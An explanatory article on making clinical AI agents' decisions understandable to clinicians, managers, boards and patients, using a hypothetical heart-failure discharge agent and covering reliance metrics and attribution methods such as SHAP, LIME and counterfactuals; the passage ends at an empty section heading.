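# Explaining the decisions of clinical AI agents to people who are not engineers

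## Clinical AI agents and the people who answer for them

A clinical AI agent is a software system that works towards a goal in a hospital or clinic over several steps. It reads the patient's record, calls other programs, and either proposes an action to staff or carries it out. It is usually built around a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which learns from large amounts of text to produce more text. Agents take over some of the steps that earlier decision-support software left to people. Hospitals have used such software for decades, but most of it only produced one alert or score at a time.

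Doctors, nurses, managers and board members must approve this work, act on it or answer for it. They know medicine or how to run a hospital, but few have any training in machine learning, so they are non-expert decision-makers in that respect only. They will still have to explain why when an agent makes a mistake about a patient, and this is harder for an agent than for a score because there is no longer a single output to explain.

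### From a score to an agent

A risk score takes a fixed set of inputs, such as age, blood results and recent admissions, and returns a number. A chatbot takes a question and returns text. Neither affects the patient until somebody reads the output and acts on it.

*Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* (Dinc and Ardic, 2026) describes agents by four functions: planning (breaking a goal into steps), action (carrying out the steps through other software), reflection (checking the results) and memory. In the paper's example, an agent told to optimise a patient's anticoagulation (blood-thinning treatment) can retrieve the guideline, assess the bleeding risk, check for drug interactions and recommend a monitoring schedule. This work used to require several separate systems or a person going between them. *AI agents in clinical practice* (Xu, Ko and Kvedar, 2026) uses a more everyday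 example to compare agents with older tools. When a user asks for help finding a clinic, an older tool returns a list of contacts, while an agent retrieves the contacts, phones the clinics and checks the user's calendar.

These functions run in a loop. The language model receives the result of each step and picks the next one, so nobody fixes the whole path in advance. In TechTarget's *AI shows promise in clinical reasoning, but human oversight remains critical*, Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, describes a suite of models with an "orchestration layer" around it, meaning software that passes work among the models. A clinician who asks why "the AI" did something is often asking about a chain of programs, possibly from different vendors.

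### A discharge agent, step by step

In a hypothetical example, a medical ward has given an AI discharge agent a standing goal: each morning, find the patients who could go home and arrange their follow-up. One patient, Mrs. K., is 74. She came in five days ago with heart failure and has improved on treatment.

The agent starts with Mrs. K.'s record. The language model requests recent notes, the medication list, blood results and vital signs, and the record system returns them. Five days in hospital generate a lot of text, so the agent works from a selection. On day three a nurse noted that Mrs. K.'s daughter, who manages her tablets, is away until next week. If the selection misses that note, the agent's later output may not show that anything is missing.

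Next, the agent calls a readmission-risk model, a separate statistical program that the hospital bought years ago. The model returns an estimated 12% chance that Mrs. K. will return to hospital within 30 days. The output includes no reasons and no indication of whether the model still works for the hospital's current patients. A model's performance can change quickly. Xu and colleagues recall the Epic Sepsis Model, a warning score whose alerts rose by 43% across 24 hospitals within three weeks of the first COVID-19 case, while the number of inpatients fell by 35%. Ward staff would notice so many extra alerts, but an agent calling the same model in the background might use the score without questioning it.

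The agent then searches the hospital's guideline library and retrieves a passage on discharge after heart failure. The search program ranks passages by how well they match the query, and staff see at most the top one. They could miss a newer version of the guideline, or an exception for patients with poor kidney function, because it ranked lower.

From all this the language model writes an intermediate conclusion that the patient is stable, is at low risk and meets the criteria. Even engineers can only partly explain how it reached that conclusion, because the model computes each word from billions of numerical weights that nobody can yet fully translate into reasons. The model may also reach a different conclusion if it is run again on the same case. A professor of medicine interviewed for *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) described asking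 a system of several agents which clinical trials a particular patient could join. The system sometimes listed four trials and sometimes listed none.

Finally, the agent recommends discharge to the physician, who can refuse, and books a cardiology appointment without needing anyone's approval. (If the clinic has no free slot, the loop repeats and the agent tries another.) Dinc and Ardic call the distinction between recommendation and execution critical, and note that many medical agents need explicit human approval for high-impact actions. Somebody still has to know about the booking, even if it seems too minor to count as high-impact, because the appointment will have to be moved if the physician keeps Mrs. K. for another week.

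The hand-offs between these steps are easy to overlook. The risk model returned 12%, the language model wrote "low risk", and the physician reads only the second. Whether 12% is low for a woman whose daughter is away is a clinical judgement, but the physician cannot see that the language model made it. A log of every step would help if the hospital kept one and someone read it. Xu and colleagues warn that errors in such chains can compound before a human intervenes, so a transcription mistake that once spoiled a note could now lead directly to a medication order. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues cite research on multi-agent medical systems in which agents that rarely fabricated information alone did so at rates approaching 14% in a pipeline, because errors from earlier components led later ones to fabricate.

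Real products are already close to this example. TransformativeMed (2026), a health software company, announced in August that its first project with a partner firm would be a discharge-planning agent, developed with an academic health system. At Sentara Health, which runs 12 hospitals in Virginia and North Carolina, case managers use a tool that does roughly the reading half of the loop. It reads the chart and summarises the last 24 hours. According to TechTarget's *How Sentara adapted clinical AI for case management*, case managers use it most on Mondays, before discharge rounds, and can click through from its statements to the source data.

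### Who has to decide

The physician or nurse at the bedside makes decisions about an individual patient, such as whether Mrs. K. goes home today, and has to make them within minutes while other patients wait. In the United States, physicians also bear legal responsibility whether they follow harmful AI advice or ignore helpful advice, according to Aránguiz Dias and colleagues' summary of malpractice law.

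The unit manager is concerned instead with the workflow, such as whether the agent should run every morning, who checks the bookings, and who covers that at weekends. A pattern of small mistakes may matter more to the manager than one bad recommendation.

Executives and boards decide whether to deploy the agent, and later whether to keep using it. Becker's Hospital Review's *Why some CIOs are reining in AI* describes how South Shore Health, a single-hospital system in Massachusetts, makes these decisions. An executive council of clinical, financial and operational leaders sets priorities over several years, and the hospital must decide how it will measure success before it evaluates a tool. For software that predicts deterioration, the measure might be changes in transfers to intensive care.

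Mrs. K. can refuse to leave or ask why she should. Xu and colleagues argue that informed consent suffers when physicians cannot explain how a system works, reasons or shares data.

### Transparency, explanation and two ways to be good

Transparency means that information about a system's data, tests, limits, use and actions is available. Explaining a particular output means telling a person why the system produced it. A hospital can have either without the other. The vendor of the discharge agent could publish every test result, and the physician could still not know why Mrs. K.'s name came up this morning. The vendor could also give a reason for every recommendation without disclosing how often the agent is wrong.

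Suppose the tidy reason is "Weight and oxygen stable for 48 hours, low readmission risk." The explanation is faithful if those facts drove the recommendation, and plausible if the physician finds it convincing. An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. Perhaps the model based its recommendation on a doctor's note from the previous evening containing the words "home tomorrow?". The stated reason would then be medically reasonable but false as an account of what happened, and the physician would think they were getting a second opinion when the model was only repeating a colleague's guess. A faithful explanation may also be implausible, because the factors that influenced the model may make no sense to a clinician.

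A post-hoc explanation is one that a separate method produces after the output, rather than one that a person reads off the model itself. An example is a chart, computed after the score, that ranks the inputs behind Mrs. K.'s 12%. The chart may well be faithful, but a reader who looks at it can judge only whether it is plausible.

### How far hospitals have got

Most agents now working in hospitals play no part in discharge decisions. In February 2026, health system executives told the trade publication Becker's Hospital Review mainly about administrative uses. Intermountain Health, which has 33 hospitals, had an agent that sorted all incoming IT tickets, more than 150,000 in five months, and others that cancelled, rescheduled and confirmed appointments. An executive at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago said high-stakes clinical use was "still in the first inning". Mass General Brigham had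 not broadly deployed autonomous clinical agents. The closest example to Mrs. K.'s case was at HonorHealth in Arizona, which used agents for follow-up after discharge and for testing before surgery, and was not yet extending them to other departments.

Surveys differ widely on how many healthcare organisations use AI agents. In research by Microsoft and the Health Management Academy, 43% of health executives said they were piloting or testing agents and 3% had them in live workflows, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *43% of healthcare leaders piloting agentic AI*. Becker's Hospital Review's *85% of healthcare leaders plan to boost agentic AI investment* reports that 61% of the 100 technology executives Deloitte surveyed in September 2025 said they were already building or implementing agent projects. The figures conflict less than they seem to, because half of Deloitte's respondents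 worked for health insurance plans and "building" is a much earlier stage than "live". The 3% is the more useful guide to what happens on wards, though Microsoft sells agents and the figure is now most of a year old.

The parts of a discharge agent are far more common in hospitals than complete agents. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analysed survey answers from 2,203 hospitals, collected between April and October 2025. About 70% used AI to predict inpatients' risks or the course of their health, 53% to help with scheduling and 34% to generate discharge summaries. The survey did not measure agents, but it suggests that many hospitals could assemble one from software they already own. Connecting the parts is also getting easier. Over half of those hospitals use Epic's record system, and in October 2026 Epic launched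 a feature that lets its agents look up information and perform tasks in other companies' applications (Landi, 2026, *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps*). The feature also works with agents that organisations create themselves. In England the health service is giving 505,000 staff access to Microsoft's Copilot assistant and tools for building agents. Microsoft (2026) lists helping ward clerks with discharge processes among the expected uses.

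More clinical uses are on the way. Epic is exploring agents for routine visits (Diaz, 2026, *Epic explores AI agents for routine visits*). In June, ARPA-H, a US federal research agency, chose teams for a three-year effort to build the first autonomous agent with Food and Drug Administration authorisation to care for heart patients (Shroff, 2026, *NHS rolls out Microsoft Copilot to 505,000 clinicians*). Hospital technology chiefs still hold some uses back (Bruce, 2026, *The AI tools health systems still won't deploy*). The American Medical Association has issued a governance framework for agents, one of several that industry groups have written in the absence of federal rules (Vaidya, 2026, *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*).

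There is little evidence yet that clinical AI agents benefit patients. Xu and colleagues graded 29 agents found in a literature search that ended in October 2025. Twenty had no peer-reviewed evaluation. The other nine had only early observational, simulated or laboratory evidence, and none had a prospective study of its effect on clinical work.

### What clinicians expect to answer for

Agents are hard to count partly because people disagree about what an agent is. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues interviewed 20 people in the United States between August and December 2025, mostly researchers and developers, with a few clinicians. Developers described agents in terms of planning, memory and tool use, while those closer to patients meant something more modest, such as automating a workflow with set steps. Nearly all said that a human still oversees the systems in clinical use, and one called current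 products "0% autonomous". Aránguiz Dias and colleagues worry that the loose vocabulary lets everyone place responsibility elsewhere, with the developer saying the product is only a tool, the hospital pointing to the vendor's promises, and the clinician left with the liability.

Clinicians in Germany seem to expect exactly that. *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* (Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues, 2026) reports video interviews with 11 physicians and 14 nurses, held between November 2025 and February 2026 and lasting 30 to 45 minutes each. Every interview began with the same short briefing on what agentic AI means. The participants were volunteers, largely imagining systems they had never used, so the study is evidence of their expectations and cannot show how agents affect a ward.

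The physicians and nurses expected to hand over tasks but keep the blame. Physicians talked about accountability when something goes wrong. Nurses talked more about having to spot the error and step in, and one pointed out that a patient harmed by the AI would come to the staff about it, not to the AI. Both groups were fairly relaxed about agents doing scheduling and documentation, but much less so about tasks that involved risk or professional judgement. The discharge agent does both kinds of task, since it handles booking and also makes a recommendation.

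They also doubted that the work would shrink. Several described a new layer of monitoring, checking and correcting, which Mache and colleagues call "second-order workload". One nurse expected never to be quite finished, because the system would keep running in the background after the shift. The same nurse also feared that people would stop questioning a system "because it usually works". Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice without enough checking. Both fears could come true on the same ward if checking wears staff out at first and they stop doing it within six months.

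When asked what would make such systems acceptable, a physician said that trust in clinical care was impossible without understanding why a system acts. The nurses made more practical requests. One wanted to know what the agent had done and where it had made changes, especially any that affected the patient. Another wanted to know the reason for an action and "what I can do if I disagree". By that standard, Mrs. K.'s nurse needs a way to stop the discharge and move the appointment, as well as a sentence about stable oxygen.

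## What a decision-maker needs to understand

The nurse wanted to know both the reason for an action and what to do about disagreeing with it. These are separate requests, and a hospital could meet one while neglecting the other. Managers and boards also need to know how far they can trust the system in general, not just in one patient's case.

A person may understand three things about an agent. The first is why it produced a particular output, such as why Mrs. K.'s name appeared on this morning's list. The second is when the system as a whole deserves trust: which patients and tasks it handles well, how often it goes wrong, and whether that has changed recently. The third is how to contest or stop it, which includes knowing whom to tell, what a refusal undoes, and who takes over the work.

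### Reasons, reliability and control

A hospital can supply either reasons or reliability figures without the other, as with explanation and transparency. Even a physician who had both could refuse Mrs. K.'s discharge without realising that her cardiology appointment was still booked.

*Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes intrinsic trust, which comes from seeing reasoning that makes sense, from extrinsic trust, which comes from evidence of past performance. Its interviewees were psychologists at a Danish online clinic who were trying out a model that predicts which of four treatments suits a new patient. They liked seeing what counted for and against each prediction because it resembled their own way of thinking. They also asked for continuing evaluation data, and they trusted the model only for low-risk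 work such as screening before an interview. A senior cardiologist quoted in *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* cared more about performance, and wanted proof that a tool worked safely "in our patients and in our hospital". Some researchers argue that testing matters more than explanation.

Neither sort of trust helps a person respond to a mistake they have spotted. In *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026) reanalysed interviews with eight Dutch clinicians and eight AI experts. The clinicians largely left questions of trust and accountability to their institutions, yet reported limited legal and organisational support for responding to errors. They wanted to know how to use an output and act on it within their normal work, while the experts concentrated on technical characteristics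 and performance figures. A vendor with the experts' priorities might give a ward an accuracy table when the staff wanted to know what to do with a borderline patient.

A doctor who disagrees with a risk score can ignore it, but an agent may already have acted by the time anyone objects. Staff therefore need to know what it has done, what it will do next and which steps they can reverse. They also need the authority to intervene, so someone on every shift, including the night shift, needs to be allowed to stop the agent. One theme Mache and colleagues drew from their German interviews was that meaningful human control depends on how the hospital organises the work.

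### What each role would ask

Applied to the discharge agent, the three kinds of understanding lead to different questions for different people.

| Role | Why this output? | When can we trust the system? | How do we contest or stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | Which facts put Mrs. K. on the list, and did the agent see the note about her daughter? | How well does it do with heart failure patients of her age? | If I refuse, does the appointment move too? |
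| Nurse | What has it changed since my last shift, and why? | Which of its tasks go wrong often enough that I should check them? | Can I pause the discharge myself, or whom do I call? |
| Unit manager | Why did it list twice as many patients this week? | How many bookings did staff have to correct last month? | Who can switch it off on a Sunday, and who does its work then? |
| Executive or board member | Why did it recommend discharge in the case that led to a complaint? | Did anyone test it on our patients, and have readmissions changed? | What result would make us withdraw it, and does the contract let us? |
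| Patient | Why am I going home today? | How often is it wrong about people like me? | Can a person check this before I leave? |

The physician needs an answer about one patient before the round moves on. The board can wait weeks, but it needs answers about thousands of patients, such as the readmission rate, which it could not learn from explanations of individual decisions.

Patients get the least information. Brown and Yamoah (2026), in *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, describe tuberculosis screening in Tanzania, where software can classify chest X-rays without a trained human reader on site. By their account, nobody tells patients that software read the image or how often it errs, and patients have no formal way to ask for a human check before the clinic sends them for more tests or sends them home. Brown and Yamoah distinguish this failure of communication, which a clinic could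 correct without any advance in computer science, from the technical problem that even developers may be unable to interpret the model's reasoning. Their paper relies on published accounts of deployments, and they point out that nobody has systematically studied how patients in the region understand such systems. *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency* supports the general point with interviews in which participants feared that a lack of transparency would reduce their control over their own health. Although the law might entitle Mrs. K. to an explanation, she cannot ask for a human check of a recommendation she has never heard of.

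### What a hospital panel in Geneva asked for

Most lists of what clinical AI should disclose come from regulators and technical experts. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues, 2026) instead asked people at Geneva University Hospitals what they would need to know. The 31 participants, chosen from 44 applicants, included 11 health professionals, four software developers, six administrative and communication staff, four patient partners and three medical students. Between 20 and 29 people attended each of the six one-hour workshops. All 29 who answered the opening questionnaire had used AI, but 13 had never come across the idea of AI transparency.

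The first workshop collected opinions on sticky notes. In the second, participants sorted 26 possible requirements into essential, useful and accessory, and were told to ignore feasibility. They ranked a way to contest decisions highest, with 84% calling the right to request human review of an automated decision essential and nobody calling it accessory. Three requirements tied at 68%: an explanation of the factors that determined the output, a statement of the model's confidence, and documentation of the training data. Only 24% thought it essential to explain how the model works in general.

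The gap between 84% and 68% may come down to four people, because the percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests that 25 people sorted the cards. In later workshops, participants also rated, on a scale from 1 to 10, the minimum transparency they would need on each requirement before accepting a given use of AI. The order changed in these ratings, with the model's confidence averaging 8.66, the determining factors 8.56 and human review 8.24. The panel clearly wanted all three, but it is less clear that it wanted human review most.

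Those ratings covered five uses of AI, each reaching further into a patient's care than the last. The average requirement was 6.54 for a public symptom chatbot, 7.18 for a tool that summarises documents for clinicians, 7.44 for triage, 7.68 for proposing a diagnosis and 7.71 for recommending treatment. Bjelogrlic and colleagues conclude that people demand more transparency as the intervention deepens, though more than half of the rise comes between the first two uses, and diagnosis and treatment scored practically the same. None of the five was an agent carrying out a chain of tasks, as the discharge agent does, but its recommendation to send Mrs. K. home would presumably belong near the top of the range.

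The averages just given come from the fourth workshop, which repeated the ratings after a briefing of up to 20 minutes. The briefing covered the "black box" problem, post-hoc explanations, chain of thought and other methods, and the limits of each. The briefing made no measurable difference to the ratings. The average for each use moved by at most a quarter of a point, while individual answers to a single item typically varied by two to four points. Bjelogrlic and colleagues suggest that what people ask for depends more on the clinical stakes and the wish for human oversight than on technical knowledge. Their data fit this explanation, but one short briefing is a weak test of the effect of training.

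Bjelogrlic and colleagues counted 151 concrete proposals that the panel judged after a session with lawyers. Participants accepted 79 unchanged and rejected two. One rejected proposal was to record the AI's involvement in the prescription or care plan, which is surprising because the group cared so much about reviewing automated decisions. Participants were also less supportive of a right to reach a human contact in the highest-stakes uses, because they doubted that the hospital could provide it.

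These findings come from volunteers at one hospital who were probably more curious about AI than their colleagues. They are also stated preferences, and a nurse who rates human review as essential in a workshop may never request it at the end of a long shift. Bjelogrlic and colleagues offer their workshop method for other hospitals to reuse and do not claim that the figures would hold elsewhere.

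### When clinicians want a reason

Interviews with clinicians show that they want an explanation at some times and not at others, which the Geneva ratings could not show. For *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026) showed 16 staff at an HIV clinic in South Carolina a mock-up of a tool that predicts when treatment will stop controlling the virus. One participant said they would click for an explanation if the prediction clashed with their own feeling about the patient, but probably wouldn't if the two matched.

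Other studies also suggest that explanations matter more when an AI's output is unexpected. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed 14 intensive care doctors and nurses in Australia and concluded that senior clinicians look at explanations mainly when an output differs from what they expected. In British interviews reported in *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, nine of 20 clinicians said an explained rationale would give them more confidence, especially for an unfamiliar suggestion. The review *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* found two further studies in which explanations mattered more when the AI might differ from the clinician. The evidence from each source is thin. In the Australian study, for instance, only two participants mentioned that clinical experience affects the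 need for explanations. But the findings are similar across different countries and specialties.

Experience also affects how much explanation people want. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of what workers need from AI, found that the same explanation could slow an expert down and still be too brief for a trainee, who needed a fuller rationale to learn from. The systems in use did not distinguish between experts and trainees, and one participant sketched two separate designs. A hospital that gives the consultant and the first-year doctor the same standard paragraph will probably annoy the consultant and tell the first-year doctor too little.

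Some requests were for things other than reasons. A prescriber in the HIV study could already see a patient's risk from the viral load and wanted "something to intervene on". Others wanted dates. One pointed out that an entry about drug use in 2022 might really come from an earlier visit, and another could not interpret a timeline that numbered the visits instead of giving the month and year. Wu and colleagues also noticed that prescribers were more sceptical and talked about liability, while support and coordination staff trusted the tool more at first and talked about how it would fit into the work.

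To test how much the content of an explanation mattered, Rahman and colleagues showed participants alerts about deteriorating patients, with explanations from two methods that disagreed about the main factors or their order. Most participants were not troubled by this, and six said that an accurate prediction mattered more than an accurate explanation. However, every alert was correct, so the exercise did not test how conflicting explanations affect people when an alert is false. Rahman and colleagues also expect clinicians to need explanations less as they get used to a tool. That would save time, but it could make it harder for staff to notice if the tool got worse.

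Looking for reasons only after a disagreement is sensible when clinicians have little time, but it misses errors when the clinician and the agent agree and are both wrong. If the agent had based its answer only on "home tomorrow?" in a colleague's note, a physician who already had the same answer in mind would see that they agreed and never open the explanation that might have revealed the agent's reliance on the note.

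### Appropriate reliance and its two rates

Clinicians often say that explanations increase their trust. In the survey from *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, a study of acute care, 79% of respondents agreed that understanding how AI produces its outputs raises trust, while 47% agreed that AI systems are reliable and accurate. More trust is an improvement only if the system is trustworthy. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) review 22 experiments and argue that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on AI well. A person may trust a system highly just because it often agrees with them.

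Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. To measure it, researchers need to know what the person would have done alone. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore have each participant decide first, then see the AI's advice, then decide again. They leave out cases where the first decision and the advice agree, because nobody can tell from those whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. Two rates describe the rest:

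- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was correct. It is the share of those cases in which the person adopts the advice.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong. It is the share of those cases in which the person resists the advice.

Both run from 0 to 1, and a person who always told good advice from bad would score 1 on each.

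In an invented example, a physician decides whether to discharge each of 100 patients, sees the agent's recommendation, and decides again. The physician in this example never changes a decision the agent agrees with.

| Physician's first decision | Agent's advice | Patients | Right final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 15 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 4 |
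| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **100** | **79** |

RAIR is 15 out of 20, or 75%, and RSR is 4 out of 10, or 40%. The agent's advice led the physician to correct 15 wrong decisions and abandon six right ones, raising the number of patients the physician was right about from 70 to 79. A hospital that tracked only accuracy would call the agent a success. Yet when the physician was right and the agent was wrong, the physician switched to the agent's answer six times out of ten. If all the agent's errors were premature discharges, six patients went home whom the physician alone would have kept in the hospital.

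The agent alone would have been right about 80 patients, one more than the physician and the agent together. The pair therefore fails Schemmer and colleagues' stricter, performance-based standard for appropriate reliance, which requires the combination to do better than both the person alone and the AI alone. If the physician had rejected nine of the ten wrong recommendations, the pair would have been right about 84 patients.

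Neither rate is enough alone, because a physician who accepts all of the AI's advice has a perfect RAIR and an RSR of zero. An explanation that only makes people more compliant will raise RAIR and lower RSR. The experiment that introduced the two rates asked 200 people to spot fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words behind the AI's verdict raised RAIR from 30% to 39% with no significant change in RSR. That is the desirable pattern, but judging hotel reviews is very different from making clinical decisions. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, about ten used these rates, and 20 drew their participants from lay people or online crowd workers.

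A hospital that wanted to calculate RAIR and RSR for its own staff would have to record the physician's judgement before the agent's list appeared, at least for a sample of patients. It would also have to establish which decisions were right. This is difficult for discharge because a patient who returns within a month may have been fit to leave, and a patient who stayed an extra week might have been fine at home. The rates count every error equally, although sending Mrs. K. home too early could do far more harm than keeping her one more night. They also omit the ten patients for whom both the physician and the agent were wrong.

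RAIR and RSR apply only to the agent's recommendations. The agent makes the cardiology booking alone, so no person makes a first decision about it. For actions like that, the hospital would learn more from measuring how often staff notice a bad booking and how long they take to undo it.

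## Explanations that rank the inputs, and models simple enough to read

The readmission-risk model that the discharge agent calls returned 12% for Mrs. K. with no explanation. To explain such a number, a hospital can keep the model and add feature attribution, a post-hoc score for how much each input contributed, or replace the model with one whose arithmetic a person can follow. Researchers usually add attribution. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit* (2026), a review of sepsis prediction, counted 64 studies that reported explanations, mostly from post-hoc methods such as SHAP and LIME.

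### How SHAP divides up a prediction

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, now one of the most popular attribution methods. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payout among players according to what each one adds. The players are the model's inputs, and the payout is the difference between one patient's predicted risk and a baseline.

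Mr. D., another patient on the ward, needs oxygen and has had several admissions this year. In this simplified example, the risk model uses only those two facts. It returns 10% for a patient with neither, 18% for oxygen need alone, 14% for prior admissions alone and 30% for both. Mr. D. has both, so SHAP divides the 20 points above the baseline between them. The amount oxygen need adds depends on whether it is counted before or after the admissions, so SHAP averages over every possible order.

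| Order | Oxygen need adds | Prior admissions add |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen need first | 8 (10% to 18%) | 12 (18% to 30%) |
| Prior admissions first | 16 (14% to 30%) | 4 (10% to 14%) |
| **Average (SHAP share)** | **12** | **8** |

For any number of inputs, the share of input *i* is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out *i*. Here n is the number of inputs, |S| is the number in the set, and v(S) is the model's estimate given only the inputs in S. The second bracket is what *i* adds to that estimate. The first is the fraction of all orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before *i*. With two inputs, each fraction is one half, so oxygen need gets ½ × 8 + ½ × 16 = 12 points and prior admissions get ½ × 4 + ½ × 12 = 8.

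Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values combine three properties. The shares add up exactly to the prediction, an absent input gets nothing, and an input's share never falls when a change to the model makes that input count for more. Most models cannot run with inputs missing, and the proof doesn't cover how to get around this. Software usually fills the gaps with values from other patients' records, so the baseline is normally an average over many patients rather than one person with neither risk factor. The number of sets doubles with every input and passes a billion at 30, so for most models the software estimates the shares from a sample.

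Even exact shares are easy to misread. Oxygen need and prior admissions add 8 and 4 points on their own. The other 8 points appear only when a patient has both, and SHAP splits them equally between the two. If Mr. D. no longer needed oxygen, the estimate would fall by 16 points, to 14%, but a physician who sees "oxygen need: +12" may expect it to fall by only 12.

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a doctor making a similar mistake with a model of heart disease. A 43-year-old patient's age has a SHAP value of −0.22, while the value for patients of 53 is about zero. The doctor naturally concludes that the model would give this patient a higher risk at 53, but that can be wrong. In one of the paper's plots, the SHAP values rise with age, yet the patient's predicted risk falls when only age changes.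 This is because age also affects the SHAP values of other inputs, such as chest pain on exercise, which the age plot doesn't show.

The doctor's reading is reliable only for an additive model, in which each input's contribution does not depend on the others. Günther and colleagues propose that vendors attach an "explanation card" to each chart, showing how much the prediction changes for similar patients as one input changes. If the range is wide, the card carries a warning not to read the chart that way. This makes the vendor responsible for stating what a reader may conclude, which seems right, since a ward physician cannot work it out.

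### Local approximations, heat maps and counterfactuals

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) approximates how the model behaves for records similar to one patient's. The software makes many altered copies of Mr. D.'s record and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original and penalising the use of many inputs. The explanation is the weight the formula gives each input. The formula matches the model well for records close to Mr. D.'s but poorly for records that differ more.

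LIME sets what counts as close by rule of thumb, as Lundberg and Lee point out, so its weights may not add up to the prediction. The weights can also change greatly with decisions that clinicians don't see. In *Evaluating XAI techniques under class imbalance using CPRD data*, LIME gave age a weight of 0.15 for one lung cancer patient when the developers had balanced the training data between people with and without the disease, and 0.01 when they had not. Some difference is legitimate because these were two different models, but a doctor looking at either chart alone would not know that a training decision had made age important or negligible.

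The usual explanation for scans and X-rays is a heat map, or saliency map, which colours the parts of the image that most affect the output. It is often made by calculating how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects that such a map shows which parts of the image the network uses but not how it uses them. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) includes two maps of the same photograph of a dog, one showing the evidence for a Siberian husky and the other for a transverse flute, and they look essentially the same. Similarly, a patch of colour over the lower left lung shows a radiologist that the area mattered, but not whether the network responded to fluid, a rib or the edge of a drain.

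Knowing which part of an image a network used can still be enough to expose a mistake. Rudin recounts how Zech and colleagues found that their X-ray network was picking up the word "portable" printed on the image, which identified the type of machine. The label is not part of the patient's chest, so colour there would be suspicious. A mistake is harder to detect when the network uses the right part of the image for the wrong reason.

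A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have produced a different result. Suppose the agent lists only patients with a risk below 15%. If Mr. D. had not needed oxygen, his estimated risk would have been 14% and he would have been on the list. People already reason about causes this way, so counterfactuals appeal to non-experts.

People may also draw false assumptions from counterfactual explanations. Günther and colleagues imagine a 32-year-old whom a bank refuses a loan and advises to raise her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. She saves for two years and applies again, assuming that extra savings can only help and that small changes elsewhere won't matter. But she is now 34 and her income has changed, and a complicated model might refuse her because of these new values, or even because she saved too much. The example card for a simpler loan model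 includes limits on its advice, which holds only if savings stay above 100 Deutschmarks and the applicant does not open a checking account. A clinical counterfactual would need similar limits, since few patients keep every other value constant while one improves.

### Attribution is not medical causation

A share describes the model's arithmetic, and it can be entirely correct and still teach the wrong medicine. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, show this with a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test. In their example:

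glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 (if the patient has diabetes) + random noise

Suppose the glucose reading is 150. After an average breakfast, with a carbohydrate value of 60, the formula predicts about 109 without diabetes and 149 with it, so diabetes is very likely. If the carbohydrate value is 120, the predictions rise to about 133 and 173. The reading is now closer to the prediction without diabetes, because the breakfast accounts for much of the glucose. A good model therefore lowers the probability of diabetes when the patient has eaten more, and the carbohydrates get a negative Shapley value. Anyone who took the chart as medical advice would wrongly conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

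Martin and Haufe remedy this by calculating the values from a diagram of what causes what, which gives the carbohydrates no importance. But somebody has to draw that diagram, which is easy for three variables and a serious research project for the hundreds in a hospital record.

Such traps are common in hospital data because the data record treatment along with illness. The sepsis review warns that a patient's dose of blood-pressure drugs, or time on a ventilator, may reflect how ill the patient was or how treatment was going. Similarly, sicker patients get oxygen, so the model associates Mr. D.'s oxygen with risk. Taking his mask away would make him worse, but it would lower the model's estimate to 14% and put him on the discharge list.

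Correlated inputs cause a different problem. Suppose Mr. D.'s record stores the same admissions count twice, under two names, and the model uses only one of them. Software that treats the inputs as independent gives 12 points to oxygen need, 8 to the count the model uses, and none to the copy. Software that accounts for the correlation treats the two counts as interchangeable, because knowing either reveals the other, and gives 3.3 points to each count and 13.3 to oxygen need. Both calculations produce legitimate Shapley values for the same patient and the same 30%. But the second gives credit to a copy the model doesn't use, and gives oxygen need more credit even though its role in the model is the same.

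Exact copies are rare in a patient's record, but near-copies are common, such as creatinine and urea, or admissions in the past six months and in the past year. Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025) also report in *Causal SHAP* that SHAP often misassigns importance when inputs are highly correlated. A reader can partly compensate by grouping related bars before judging any of them, because four short bars about previous admissions may together add up to more than the long one at the top.

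### When methods disagree

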